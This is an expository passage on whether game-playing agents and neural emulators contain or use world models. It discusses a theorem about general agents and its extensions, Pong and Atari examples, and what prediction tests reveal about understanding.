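Two of the assumptions fit Atari badly. A player doesn't observe the full state, and in Pong the score never goes down, so no sequence of actions leads from 5–0 back to 0–0 unless the game restarts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random. The extension to random choices requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

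Most Atari agents also don't accept goals as instructions. An agent that has learned only to win at Pong can play it very well without meeting the theorem's conditions. So the theorem doesn't conflict with the finding that some strong Pong agents had world models that failed when another player took over.

The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent works. It applies to any agent that meets the conditions, including an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history. Such a table would contain a model in the sense that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from it, even though no part of the table makes predictions. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't show whether an agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, or what the agent knows.

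### The emulator and the agent that uses it

The argument from prediction can be about an emulator or an agent. Andrecki and Taylor describe a test of an agent's understanding, but their example is an emulator, the network of Chiappa and colleagues, which predicts frames and doesn't choose actions.

A second Atari console running Pong would pass every prediction test. Few people would say that the console understands Pong, since programmers supplied the rules. In Block's terms, the console echoes the programmers' intelligence, as the chess player echoed the grandmasters'. A neural emulator, by contrast, had to learn the game's regularities from recordings, so its success is evidence that training extracted something general about the game. Whether this counts as understanding depends on whether understanding requires the ability to use what has been learned.

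*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as something that allows an agent to infer the current situation, imagine what could happen next and weigh possible actions. By this standard, an emulator that only generates convincing frames is at most part of a world model, because another system has to send it useful queries and act on the results.

One kind of understanding can exist without the other. The AutumnBench agent had perfect rules but used them badly, and several Pong agents played the real game very well although they had trained inside faulty models. A judge therefore learns little about an agent from testing its emulator's predictions, or about the emulator from watching the agent win.

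Testing an agent's predictions can also underestimate its understanding. Andrecki and Taylor note that an agent's internal state needs to contain only what its task requires. A program that tracks aircraft by radar represents only the aircraft, and a game-playing agent may ignore the colours of objects. Such a game-playing agent would do badly if it had to predict every pixel, even if it could predict the path of the game's ball exactly.
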